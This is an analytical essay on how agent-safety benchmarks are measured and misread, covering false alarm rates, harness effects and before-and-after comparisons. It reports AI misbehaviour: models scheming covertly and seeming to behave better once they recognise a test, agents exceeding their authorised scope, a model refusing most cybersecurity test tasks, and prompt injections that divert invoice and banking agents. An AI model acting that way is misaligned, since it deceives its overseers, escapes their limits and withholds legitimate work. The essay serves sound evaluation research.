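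For half of the alarms to be real at this attack frequency, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one legitimate action in 10,500. To show that a tool achieves this rate, a tester would need to run it on roughly 31,500 legitimate actions without a false alarm, by the same calculation that gave 6.4% for 45 prompts. Fifteen valid prompts are far too few to show this. Legitimate cases are usually easier to collect than attacks, since any company that runs an agent produces thousands of them, so toolmakers have little excuse for testing so few.

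### Weighting failures by how often they come up

Yu and colleagues propose to bring real-world frequency into the score itself:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024 and the query shares from WildChat, a large log of conversations between people and chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, two more categories dwarf the rates for self-harm and hate mentioned earlier:

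| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Bad answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only four percentage points, but the model would give a bad answer about sexual content nearly ten times as often, because people ask about it far more.

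These numbers come from the appendix of the paper's third version, where they follow from the formula (for violence, 0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012). A shorter table in the main text switches the refusal rate and result for violence with those for sexual content. Readers who rely on that table will rank the two categories in the wrong order, and recalculating from its refusal rates gives about 150 and 900 per 100,000, which are also wrong.

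Yu and colleagues say that the method preserves the ranking of models, but this is only guaranteed within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same share. On average across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests and the small model Llama 3 8B refuses 82.9%. If the categories are weighted by how often people ask about them, Opus gives about 2,000 bad answers per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370. The order reverses because Opus refuses fewer requests for sexual content, the most common category by far.

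The calculation counts an explicit story and advice on self-harm as one bad answer each, so it doesn't establish that Llama is the safer model. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third factor, severity, and try it out on copyright. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate on attacks that request protected text by rough estimates of how common such attacks are, how often infringement leads to a lawsuit and what courts award. For a platform with 1,000 daily users, the result is a liability of about $10,000 a year, which they present only as an order of magnitude. No one knows what share of jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so they used the frequency of all jailbreak attempts instead.

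Weighting by user share can also mislead readers who take the result as a comparison of how well the models respond. In their test on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol carries about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5 in scenarios about suicide attempts. Each model fell below the threshold for a good response in 12.5% of cases. The difference comes mainly from the assumed shares of users, 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. A public health agency needs the weighted figure to see where most of the harm may occur, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots should ignore it.

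This method is harder to apply to attacks on agents, because criminals repeat what succeeds. The share of invoices that carry a planted instruction therefore depends on how well the attack works, whereas the share of teenagers who ask about self-harm doesn't depend on how well a chatbot answers. A frequency measured before a tool is in wide use may be far too low once attackers have found a way around it. There is also no public log for agents comparable to WildChat for chatbots, so a company would have to estimate the frequency from its own incidents, of which it may have detected only a few. Although a range is much harder to quote than a single number, it would be more honest to report one, such as one attack per thousand to one per million actions.

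### Relative and absolute reductions

A toolmaker can describe any improvement as a relative or an absolute reduction. If attack success falls from 4% to 1%, the relative reduction is 75% and the absolute reduction is three percentage points. A fall from 80% to 20% is also a relative reduction of 75%, but it prevents 60 successful attacks per hundred attempts instead of three.

When the rate with the tool is zero, the relative reduction is always 100%. For Microsoft's engine, it would still be 100% if the rate without the engine had been 1 in 45 instead of 12 in 45. The zero is also subject to sampling error. If the underlying rate with the engine were at the upper limit of 6.4%, and the rate with instructions alone really were 26.67%, the relative reduction would be 76%. That would be a large improvement, but it would not eliminate violations.

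Relative and absolute reductions can change in opposite directions. When the number of attempts per task rose from one to 64, the BrowseSafe++ detector's relative reduction in successful attacks fell from 66% to 10%, but its absolute reduction rose from 27 to 96. With one attempt, it cut the number of successful attacks on 1,024 tasks from 41 to 14, and with 64 attempts, it cut the number from 958 to 862. The detector's sellers and critics would quote different percentages, but a user of the agent should care most that 862 attacks still succeeded.

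Relative reductions are still useful because they are more likely than absolute ones to carry over to a company that faces similar attacks at a different frequency. The company then has to multiply the relative reduction by the number of successful attacks it would otherwise expect. With the single-attempt rates of 4.00% and 1.37%, a company whose agent meets 10 such attacks a year would avoid about one successful attack every four years, while one whose agent meets 10,000 would avoid about 260 a year.

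## Whether a better score means a safer agent

Suppose a company reads that an agent's violation rate has fallen from 8% to 2%. The test was large, the counts are public, and chance can't explain the drop. To conclude that the agent is safer, the company still has to reason as follows:

- The agent's score improved.
- The benchmark measures safety.
- The agent behaves in use as it does under test.
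- Therefore the agent is safer.

Good statistics support only the first line. Whether the benchmark measures safety is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. A test can leave out part of that property, as a maths exam does if it covers only fractions. Its score can also depend on something else, as when difficult English makes a maths exam partly a test of reading.

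Prompt injection tests can have the same problem as the exam on fractions. In AgentDojo, the attacker normally has a fixed goal, such as deleting a certain file, whatever the user has asked for. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested fixed goals on seven models, and between 0.0% and 2.2% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. When the attacker aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's task, 3.4% to 16.4% succeeded on the first attempt, and up to 32.4% within three attempts. Against the invoice agent, such an attack might change the amount of a payment the user wanted to make. A near-zero success rate for fixed-goal attacks is little evidence that an agent would resist this kind.

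### Four benchmarks, four rankings

If several benchmarks all measured the same property, they should roughly agree on which agents have most of it. Li and colleagues checked this with twelve models and four benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench has no attacker, but the agent is under pressure to meet a performance target and can do so by breaking legal or ethical constraints. The table shows how often five of the models behaved unsafely:

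| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To measure agreement, they used a statistic called Kendall's W. It starts by ranking the models on each benchmark and adding up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models are always near the top and others always near the bottom, so the totals are far apart. If the benchmarks disagree, the totals bunch together. For *m* benchmarks and *n* models without ties,

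W = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if all the totals are equal.

The result was W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, which means that random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so these benchmarks agreed less than expected by chance. They could still be related, because the calculation used only the 11 models that finished every benchmark, and with so few, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. InjecAgent also barely distinguishes between the models, because ten of the 11 tied at zero.

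Benchmarks of different risks can rank the same agents differently and still be accurate, just as tests of blood pressure and eyesight can rank patients differently. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests from users without teaching it to ignore instructions in an email, and neither skill necessarily stops it from cheating to meet a target. When scores differ for this reason, it is a mistake to treat any one of them as a measure of overall safety.

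That explanation doesn't work for AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection. Three leading models followed the attacker's instructions every time on one benchmark and never on the other. Li and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is real, because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones.

Another possibility is that the AgentDojo column is inverted. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. They appear to have used the version documented in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which describes this score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds the opposite measure, "targeted attack success rate", in brackets. If the score was already the attack success rate, subtracting it from one would turn 0% into 100%.

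Other results make the 100% figure surprising. In 2025 Inspect Evals measured attack success rates of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, both much older models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports 9.5% to 12.5% for Opus 4.6 under injection attacks in what appear to be legal tasks. It also reports 58% to 59% for GPT-5.4, so a high rate for that model isn't absurd. Li and colleagues point out that models rank similarly across four of AgentDojo's settings, but the rankings would be just as similar if all the scores were reversed.

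The published table can't settle the question, but the answer greatly affects W. Recalculating W from the rounded table gives 0.15, or 0.19 with a correction for ties. With the AgentDojo column reversed, W would be 0.45, or 0.56 with the correction, and the higher value would be statistically significant. Much of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would then rank last of the 11 models on every benchmark. Until someone checks the original scores, W = 0.10 is weak evidence that agent-safety benchmarks contradict each other.

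There is firmer evidence that an agent can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had three models attack and defend against each other in 21 scenarios. The researchers then repeated some scenarios with a single attacker and 60 attempts per defender:

| Attack success against | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 scenarios, first round | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
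| Protecting a secret, repeated | 63% | 23% | 20% |
| Resisting fabricated authority, repeated | 0% | 2% | 78% |

Opus has the best average but is by far the worst at protecting the secret. Both rows of repeated tests used the same attacker and scoring, so differences between benchmarks can't explain the reversal. A company whose agent handles passwords would do better to look at the row for secrets than at the average.

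### Safety scores that follow capability

A score can also improve because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as presenting capability improvements as safety progress, and tests how easily benchmarks allow it.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put them on a common scale. Then they calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. They used this combination, which accounted for 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking by capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

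| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising ethical norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

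A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that the model was more truthful, when it was mostly better at answering questions. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict from a benchmark's description how its scores would correlate with capability, so they recommend reporting that correlation for every new safety benchmark.

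Calibration is one example of how the confusion arises. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. Ren and colleagues say the Brier score may be fine for comparing calibration methods on the same model but is highly misleading for comparing different models.

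An improvement can be worth having even when the correlation is high. If a more capable agent misreads fewer invoices, it sends less money to the wrong people, and its owner is safer whatever the cause. But the owner should credit the better model, not a safety programme. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero. Their results also come from chat models that are now old, and a correlation across 26 models can change with a different set of models.

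Later findings on agents are more mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Both models score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, so general capability doesn't explain the difference in attack success.

Sometimes an agent seems safe because it is incompetent. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, injections succeeded 30.9% of the time against the open model OSS-120B, about half the rate for GPT-5.4. The paper attributes this to OSS-120B's limited ability to handle long text, which causes it to miss the planted instructions. Fixing that limitation could make the agent more useful but worsen its safety score. Li and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to compare safety between agents that complete similar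 shares of their legitimate tasks.

### Faulty tasks and graders

Even a well-chosen benchmark can have bugs. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) gives an example from TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents. A customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should check the ticket and refuse. An agent that does nothing also passes, because the ticket remains unrefunded. Enough tasks have this flaw that a do-nothing agent outscores a real model (o4-mini-high according to Kang's talk, o3-mini according to its written summary).

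In another case, Sakana AI used KernelBench to grade its AI system's programs for graphics chips. Of the programs that passed, 31% were incorrect. Kang also estimates that fixing the errors in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changes about 24% of leaderboard rankings. He and his co-authors wrote a checklist for finding such faults. It covers the task, which an agent shouldn't be able to pass by doing nothing, and the grader, which should pass an agent only if it has done the job. They found problems in nearly every agent benchmark that the leading AI companies widely use.

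These are capability benchmarks, but safety benchmarks also have faults. NIST reports that its AI testing centre, CAISI, fixed bugs in AgentDojo's default attack scenarios. A bug in a safety test can be harder to notice than one in a capability test. A broken email tool makes a capable agent look incompetent, but it makes a vulnerable agent look safe, because the grader records a failed attack when the attacker's instruction never arrives or the agent can't carry it out.

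A deliberate design choice can also distort a score. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attacker's account number also belongs to one of the user's legitimate contacts. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes the effect on a tool that keeps a list of trusted accounts. If the list includes the account, every injected payment to it gets through, and if it doesn't, the tool blocks a legitimate change to the user's rent payments. The tool gets a bad result either way, even though a real attacker's account rarely belongs to one of the victim's legitimate contacts.

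### Agents that behave differently under test

An agent may behave differently outside a benchmark, even if the benchmark is sound and measures the right thing. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested one set-up that had an attack success rate of zero on the researchers' own test because the model refused the attacks. The same set-up let 1.9% of attacks through on AgentDojo's banking tasks, so the zero depended on how the model reacted to one particular setting.

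A bigger worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. This came up in a study of scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for such behaviour, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written safety principles before acting, then measured how often they took covert actions in situations unlike those in training. The rate fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

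But the trained models also became more aware that they were being tested. The researchers warned that this awareness can reduce visible scheming without changing the model's aims. The summary of *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), a talk about the study, also lists this awareness as a difficulty for both training and evaluation.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, all the covert actions come from tests it doesn't recognise:

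rate on unrecognised tests = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose o3 recognised none of the tests before training and half of them afterwards. Its rate on unrecognised tests would then be 0.8% instead of 0.4%, and the reduction would be about sixteenfold instead of thirtyfold, which is still a big improvement. Recognition could explain the entire fall only if the trained model recognised about 97% of the tests (1 − 0.4/13).

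These shares are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. The study depended heavily on being able to read that reasoning, and the researchers warned against training methods that would make it less transparent. Rare but serious failures remained even after training.

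A policy engine's decisions don't depend on whether the model suspects it is being tested. But if the agent behaves unusually well under test, it will attempt fewer forbidden actions than it would in use, and testers will underestimate how many violations get past the engine. A model recognizing a test is a bigger problem for training and instructions, because their effect depends entirely on the model's choices.

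### Reading what the agent did

Many of these problems are visible in the transcript, the log of everything the agent wrote, did and received from its tools. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Each task was to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The benchmark score was the share of tasks a model solved at least once.

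One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered them through the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The score counted these refusals as failures, so the model may have been considerably more capable than it looked. A regulator who used the score to judge whether B4 could help a hacker would have been wrongly reassured, because someone might find a way around the refusals.

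Other models gave up more gradually. They stopped using their tools and wrote long messages asking for help or explaining that the task was impossible. Two models barely used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high". A pass rate does not record any of these behaviors.

The institute describes the results as preliminary. People read only a sample of the transcripts, and simple programs checked the rest for features such as length and certain phrases. For some questions, a language model labelled the messages in a small subset, and the researchers only spot-checked its labels. They don't know how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems.

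Still, this kind of check is affordable. Using a language model to search 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30. The institute recommends that testers look for signs that their own results are wrong, use more than one method, and publish what they find. For a prompt injection test, a toolmaker could report how often the agent read the planted instruction.

### What imperfect benchmarks are good for

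Every test leaves something out, so a company that waited for a perfect benchmark would have to release its agent untested. An imperfect benchmark can still be useful if people draw narrower conclusions from it.

A better score can rule out very high failure rates. When InjecAgent came out in 2024, GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the attacker used stronger wording. Ten of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested followed none of the planted instructions in 50 cases with the stronger wording. The upper end of the 95% interval for 0 of 50 is 7%, so these models very probably don't share GPT-4's weakness to this kind of attack. They may have other weaknesses, and their developers may have trained them on similar examples.

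A benchmark can also reveal regressions when a developer repeats it after an update, even if its scores don't predict how often attacks will succeed in use. For this purpose, it only has to respond consistently to the same weakness. AgentDojo seems to do this reasonably well. In pairwise comparisons of four of its settings, the correlations between model rankings were 0.76 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order. The developer would still need to check that the update didn't change the harness or fix a bug that had been hiding successful attacks.

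Bad results are usually more informative than good ones. If an agent sends money to an attacker in a realistic test, it can be manipulated, and it might do worse in real use if it suspected it was being tested. If the agent doesn't send the money, it may be safe, or it may have recognised the test, missed the attacker's instruction or faced a weak attack.

Testers need to check bad results as well as good ones. ToolEmu, an early agent-safety benchmark, uses a language model to imitate the agent's tools, and the imitations sometimes behave in ways real tools would not. Human reviewers judged that only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be real risks outside the test.

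## When a gain can be credited to a tool

A company installs a policy engine on its invoice agent in March, and by May the agent does harm in 2% of runs, down from 8%. Even if both rates are accurate, the company doesn't yet know how much the engine contributed. The model's supplier may have released a better version in April, or the finance department may have stopped giving the agent its hardest invoices. To say that a tool improves an agent is to claim that the same agent would have done worse without it.

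A tester can estimate how much of a gain comes from the tool by running the agent on the same tasks with and without it. Everything else must stay the same, including the model version, the harness, the attacker and the limits on time, steps and attempts. The tester should count finished work and harm, which are what the user cares about, rather than alarms or blocked calls. The tester should also count the money spent on the tool, the delay it adds and the work abandoned because of it.

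### The same tasks, twice

Here are invented results for 200 tasks:

| | Harm with the tool | No harm with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the tool | 30 | 30 |
| No harm without the tool | 10 | 130 |

Harm falls from 60 tasks to 40, or from 30% to 20%. Only the 40 tasks with different results in the two runs affect the size of the change:

change in harm rate = (tasks that got worse − tasks that got better) ÷ all tasks = (10 − 30) ÷ 200 = −10 points

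Because both versions face the same tasks, neither can get an easier set by luck. The 95% interval for the reduction is 4 to 16 points. It would have been 2 to 18 if the testers had given each version its own 200 tasks and found the same two rates. The table, unlike the two totals alone, also shows the ten tasks in which the agent did harm only when it had the tool, perhaps because the engine blocked a safe route and the agent found a worse one.

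*AgentGuard* (2026) measures the safety gains and losses from adding 15 guardrails to a coding agent, in 300 runs of 100 tasks. It counts a gain when the guardrails prevent an abnormal action that occurs without them, and a loss when an abnormal action appears only with them. It also reports the average overhead per run, and that 55 of the 300 runs (18%) lost useful work. The paper says the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a guardrail stops it, instead of giving up on work it could have finished.

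Some gains and losses would appear even without the tool, because agents behave differently from run to run. Testers can measure this variation by running the agent twice without the tool. If 15 tasks improved and 15 got worse between those two runs, up to half of the 30 improvements in the table might be due to chance. Chance alone would still not easily explain why 30 tasks improved and only 10 got worse.

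*The Missing Boundary* (2026) is a good example of changing only one thing. It studies agents that lose control after a restriction on their actions degrades. All the models had the same tools, permissions, budget and output format. The researchers collected 250 high-risk runs, then paired each with a run that had the original restriction intact and the same task pressure and opportunities for harm. They also compared agents that kept the restriction in full, lost it, or got a shortened history that preserved it, with 100 runs for each condition.

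An ablation is a test that removes or changes one component of a system at a time. Safety products often need one because they combine several components. *MetaAct* (2026) turns rules into code that makes forbidden actions unavailable to an agent. In its ablation, removing the forbidden actions was enough to reduce violations to zero. Adding a message when a rule applied gave the largest gain in the agent's task score, 8.63 points. Without the ablation, a reader might have credited all of that gain to the code.

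### What else changed

The company with the invoice agent can't repeat the spring without its policy engine. But suppose some of its departments never installed the engine, and harm in those departments fell from 8% to 4% over the same months. The company can subtract the change that happened anyway:

effect of the engine = (2% − 8%) − (4% − 8%) = −2 points

Difference in differences subtracts the change in departments without the engine from the change in departments that installed it. This gives an estimated gain of two points from the engine, compared with six from the simple before-and-after comparison. The method assumes that all the departments would have changed by the same amount without the engine. That assumption would be wrong if the most careful departments were the ones that installed it.

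A comparison between two models can have a similar problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI says the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in 0% of cases. Readers can't tell from this wording whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. If Astra had them, the fall could be due to the new model, the safeguards or both. If it didn't, the fall can be credited to the new model as a whole, but not to any particular safety measure in its training.

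A tool can also appear to improve because it was tuned on the same cases used to score it. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with agents that learn from their own experience. In existing benchmarks, the training and test tasks aren't always designed so that a better test score can be credited to what the agent learned, and the model may already have seen the test material elsewhere.

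Toolmakers should put as much effort into the baseline as into the tool. If they spend a month adjusting a policy engine and five minutes writing the instruction it is compared with, the result partly reflects that difference in effort.

Dropping runs can change a result even if nobody edits a score. *REDAgentBench* (Chen et al., 2026) has 1,661 cases of someone trying to make an agent do harm through email, banking and other simulated services. Daniel Vaughan's blog on the coding agent Codex lists the benchmark's results for one model, Qwen-plus, in three harnesses. For one of them, OpenClaw, it gives 1,001 harmful runs and a rate of 66.6%, but 1,001 of 1,661 is 60.3%. The two numbers agree only if about 1,500 cases were counted. At 60.3%, OpenClaw would have the lowest rate of the three harnesses instead of the second lowest. The cause may be a typing error or excluded runs, and a reader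 can't tell which.

If an engine crashes in the middle of a task, the tester has to decide whether to count the run as safe, a failure or no result. Leaving the run out favours the tool if the engine crashes mostly on difficult cases. When a harness can't run a case at all, *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 328 cases, sensibly leaves the case unscored instead of treating it as safe, and marks the affected totals as not directly comparable with the others.

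### The weakest rival

Microsoft's red-team test, described earlier, compared the company's policy engine with prompt-based safety instructions. Even if run perfectly, that test would show only that the engine works better than those particular instructions. A buyer could instead use a better instruction, a reminder just before a risky action, a classifier, a rival engine, or a payment limit in the banking software. To claim that a tool is the best choice, its maker has to compare it with the best alternative the buyer could get for similar money and effort.

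REDAgentBench replayed cases in which agents had done harm in three versions: one with a reminder of the specific policy that applied, one in which the agent reminded itself, and one with neutral text added. According to Vaughan's blog, the policy reminder prevented 368 of 434 harmful runs (85%) and lowered the rate of harm by 74.19 percentage points. Self-reminders helped moderately, and neutral text had no meaningful effect.

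The neutral text matters because all of the cases had already gone wrong once, and since agents vary from run to run, some would go right the second time without any help. The published numbers are consistent with 496 replayed cases, of which 434 (87.5%) ended in harm again without a reminder and 66 (13.3%) with one. If so, comparing the original runs with the reminded ones would have credited the reminder with a reduction of 87 percentage points instead of 74. The neutral text also rules out the possibility that any extra paragraph would have had the same effect.

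Suppose a toolmaker tested a policy engine on those 496 cases and 5% ended in harm. The engine would reduce the rate of harm by 82.5 percentage points compared with no protection, but by only 8.3 points compared with the reminder. Both figures would be correct, but a buyer who could add the reminder for almost nothing should pay only for the 8.3-point reduction.

The reminder's result is close to a best case. The reminder named the constraint that applied to each case, whereas a working system must choose the right rule without knowing what is about to go wrong. Agents had already failed in these cases, so the reduction would be much smaller on ordinary tasks, where there is less harm to prevent. Vaughan concludes that a specific reminder is far more effective than a general policy statement, but none of the three versions he describes contained a general statement.

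MetaAct found nearly the opposite. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the violation rate was 0.390 when the prompt stated the rules and 0.400 when nothing constrained the agents. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the rate was 0.700 either way. When a guard enforced the same rules in code, the rates fell to 0.010 and 0. The same guard also detected the violations, so near-zero rates were to be expected. This doesn't affect the comparison between 0.390 and 0.400, because the guard blocked nothing in either condition.

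An instruction can be a strong alternative to a safety tool or useless, depending on its wording, when it appears and the task. A toolmaker who compares a tool with "prompting" should publish the prompt and show that someone tried to make it work.

### One model, two harnesses

The largest recent demonstration of a harness's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a capability benchmark made up of turn-based puzzle games. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

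ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra in both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

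| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The Provider Adapter scored 36 points higher than the Standard harness when both ran at maximum effort and 80 points higher when both ran at low effort, and its runs cost less at every setting. How much Astra gained from extra reasoning also depended on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the Provider Adapter.

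The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% there, so Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at these games when it has to manage its own notes. The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra, with its maker's memory features, plays these games almost perfectly by the benchmark's measure. Neither score shows that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that.

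The widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used a different harness for each model. The technology news site TNW also published it, then corrected the impression in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Of the 92 points between those scores, 55 separate the two models in the Standard harness. The other 37 come from giving Astra a different harness and effort setting. Sol would probably have gained from the change too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

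OpenAI has a fair argument for its harness. ChatGPT and Codex use the same two settings, so a test without them measures a product that few customers have. ARC Prize wants to know whether a model can work with a minimal interface, and it needs to use the same interface for every company to compare them fairly. The lower score is more relevant to a company that builds its own simple harness, and the higher score is more relevant to one that uses OpenAI's.

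Harnesses also affect safety scores. In REDAgentBench, Qwen-plus did harm in 69.9% of cases in a harness called Hermes and 61.1% in Codex. A toolmaker who took the baseline from Hermes and tested a safety tool in Codex could report a reduction of 8.8 percentage points even if the tool did nothing. Vaughan attributes Codex's lower rate to its sandbox and the way it handles tools, but the comparison doesn't show which feature was responsible. To find out, someone would have to switch them off one at a time.

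HarnessSafe measures the harness and the model together. One experiment compares seven combinations of the two. Codex ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Hermes ran on another company's model, Kimi K3, so a difference between their results could come from the harness or the model. In a second experiment, the researchers kept Claude Code as the harness and changed only the model.

### What happened to programmers

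Researchers have done few long studies of how safety tools for agents affect everyday use. They have done several on AI tools for programmers, and these show that both people's impressions and counts of activity can differ greatly from actual results.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 of their own tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Yet according to the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research*, the developers thought AI was speeding them up, so even experts judging their own work got the direction of the effect wrong. The tools are now old, so the trial doesn't show how useful AI is today.

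METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the result an unreliable signal. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. METR estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for developers from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. The true speed-up could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the trial, because the developers who stayed away are likely those who depend most on AI.

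Developers could also withhold tasks. A participant in the first trial explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they didn't submit work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Randomisation makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it can't account for tasks that nobody submitted. METR thinks developers probably got a bigger boost in early 2026 than a year before. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's warning that the data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Some people nevertheless shared the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

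### Twice the pull requests

A company that counts output instead of relying on impressions has to choose what to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. (This is a different He from the one whose team trained models to resist prompt injection.) The company counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the shared code. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the starting level.

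Not all of that increase can be credited to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This is the same calculation as for the departments with and without a policy engine, except that developers started at different times. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compared each new user only with developers who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice, but the exact size remains uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI.

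The company's developers also got access to three new AI models during the study. To see whether the data could separate the effects of those releases, He and colleagues added a fake release in August 2025, when no model came out. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they couldn't credit the gains to any particular model.

They did find evidence that developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when a developer started using AI, with little change at the announcement itself. But the costs were considerable:

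- The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
- Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring. The study acknowledges that it doesn't measure how valuable the extra code was.

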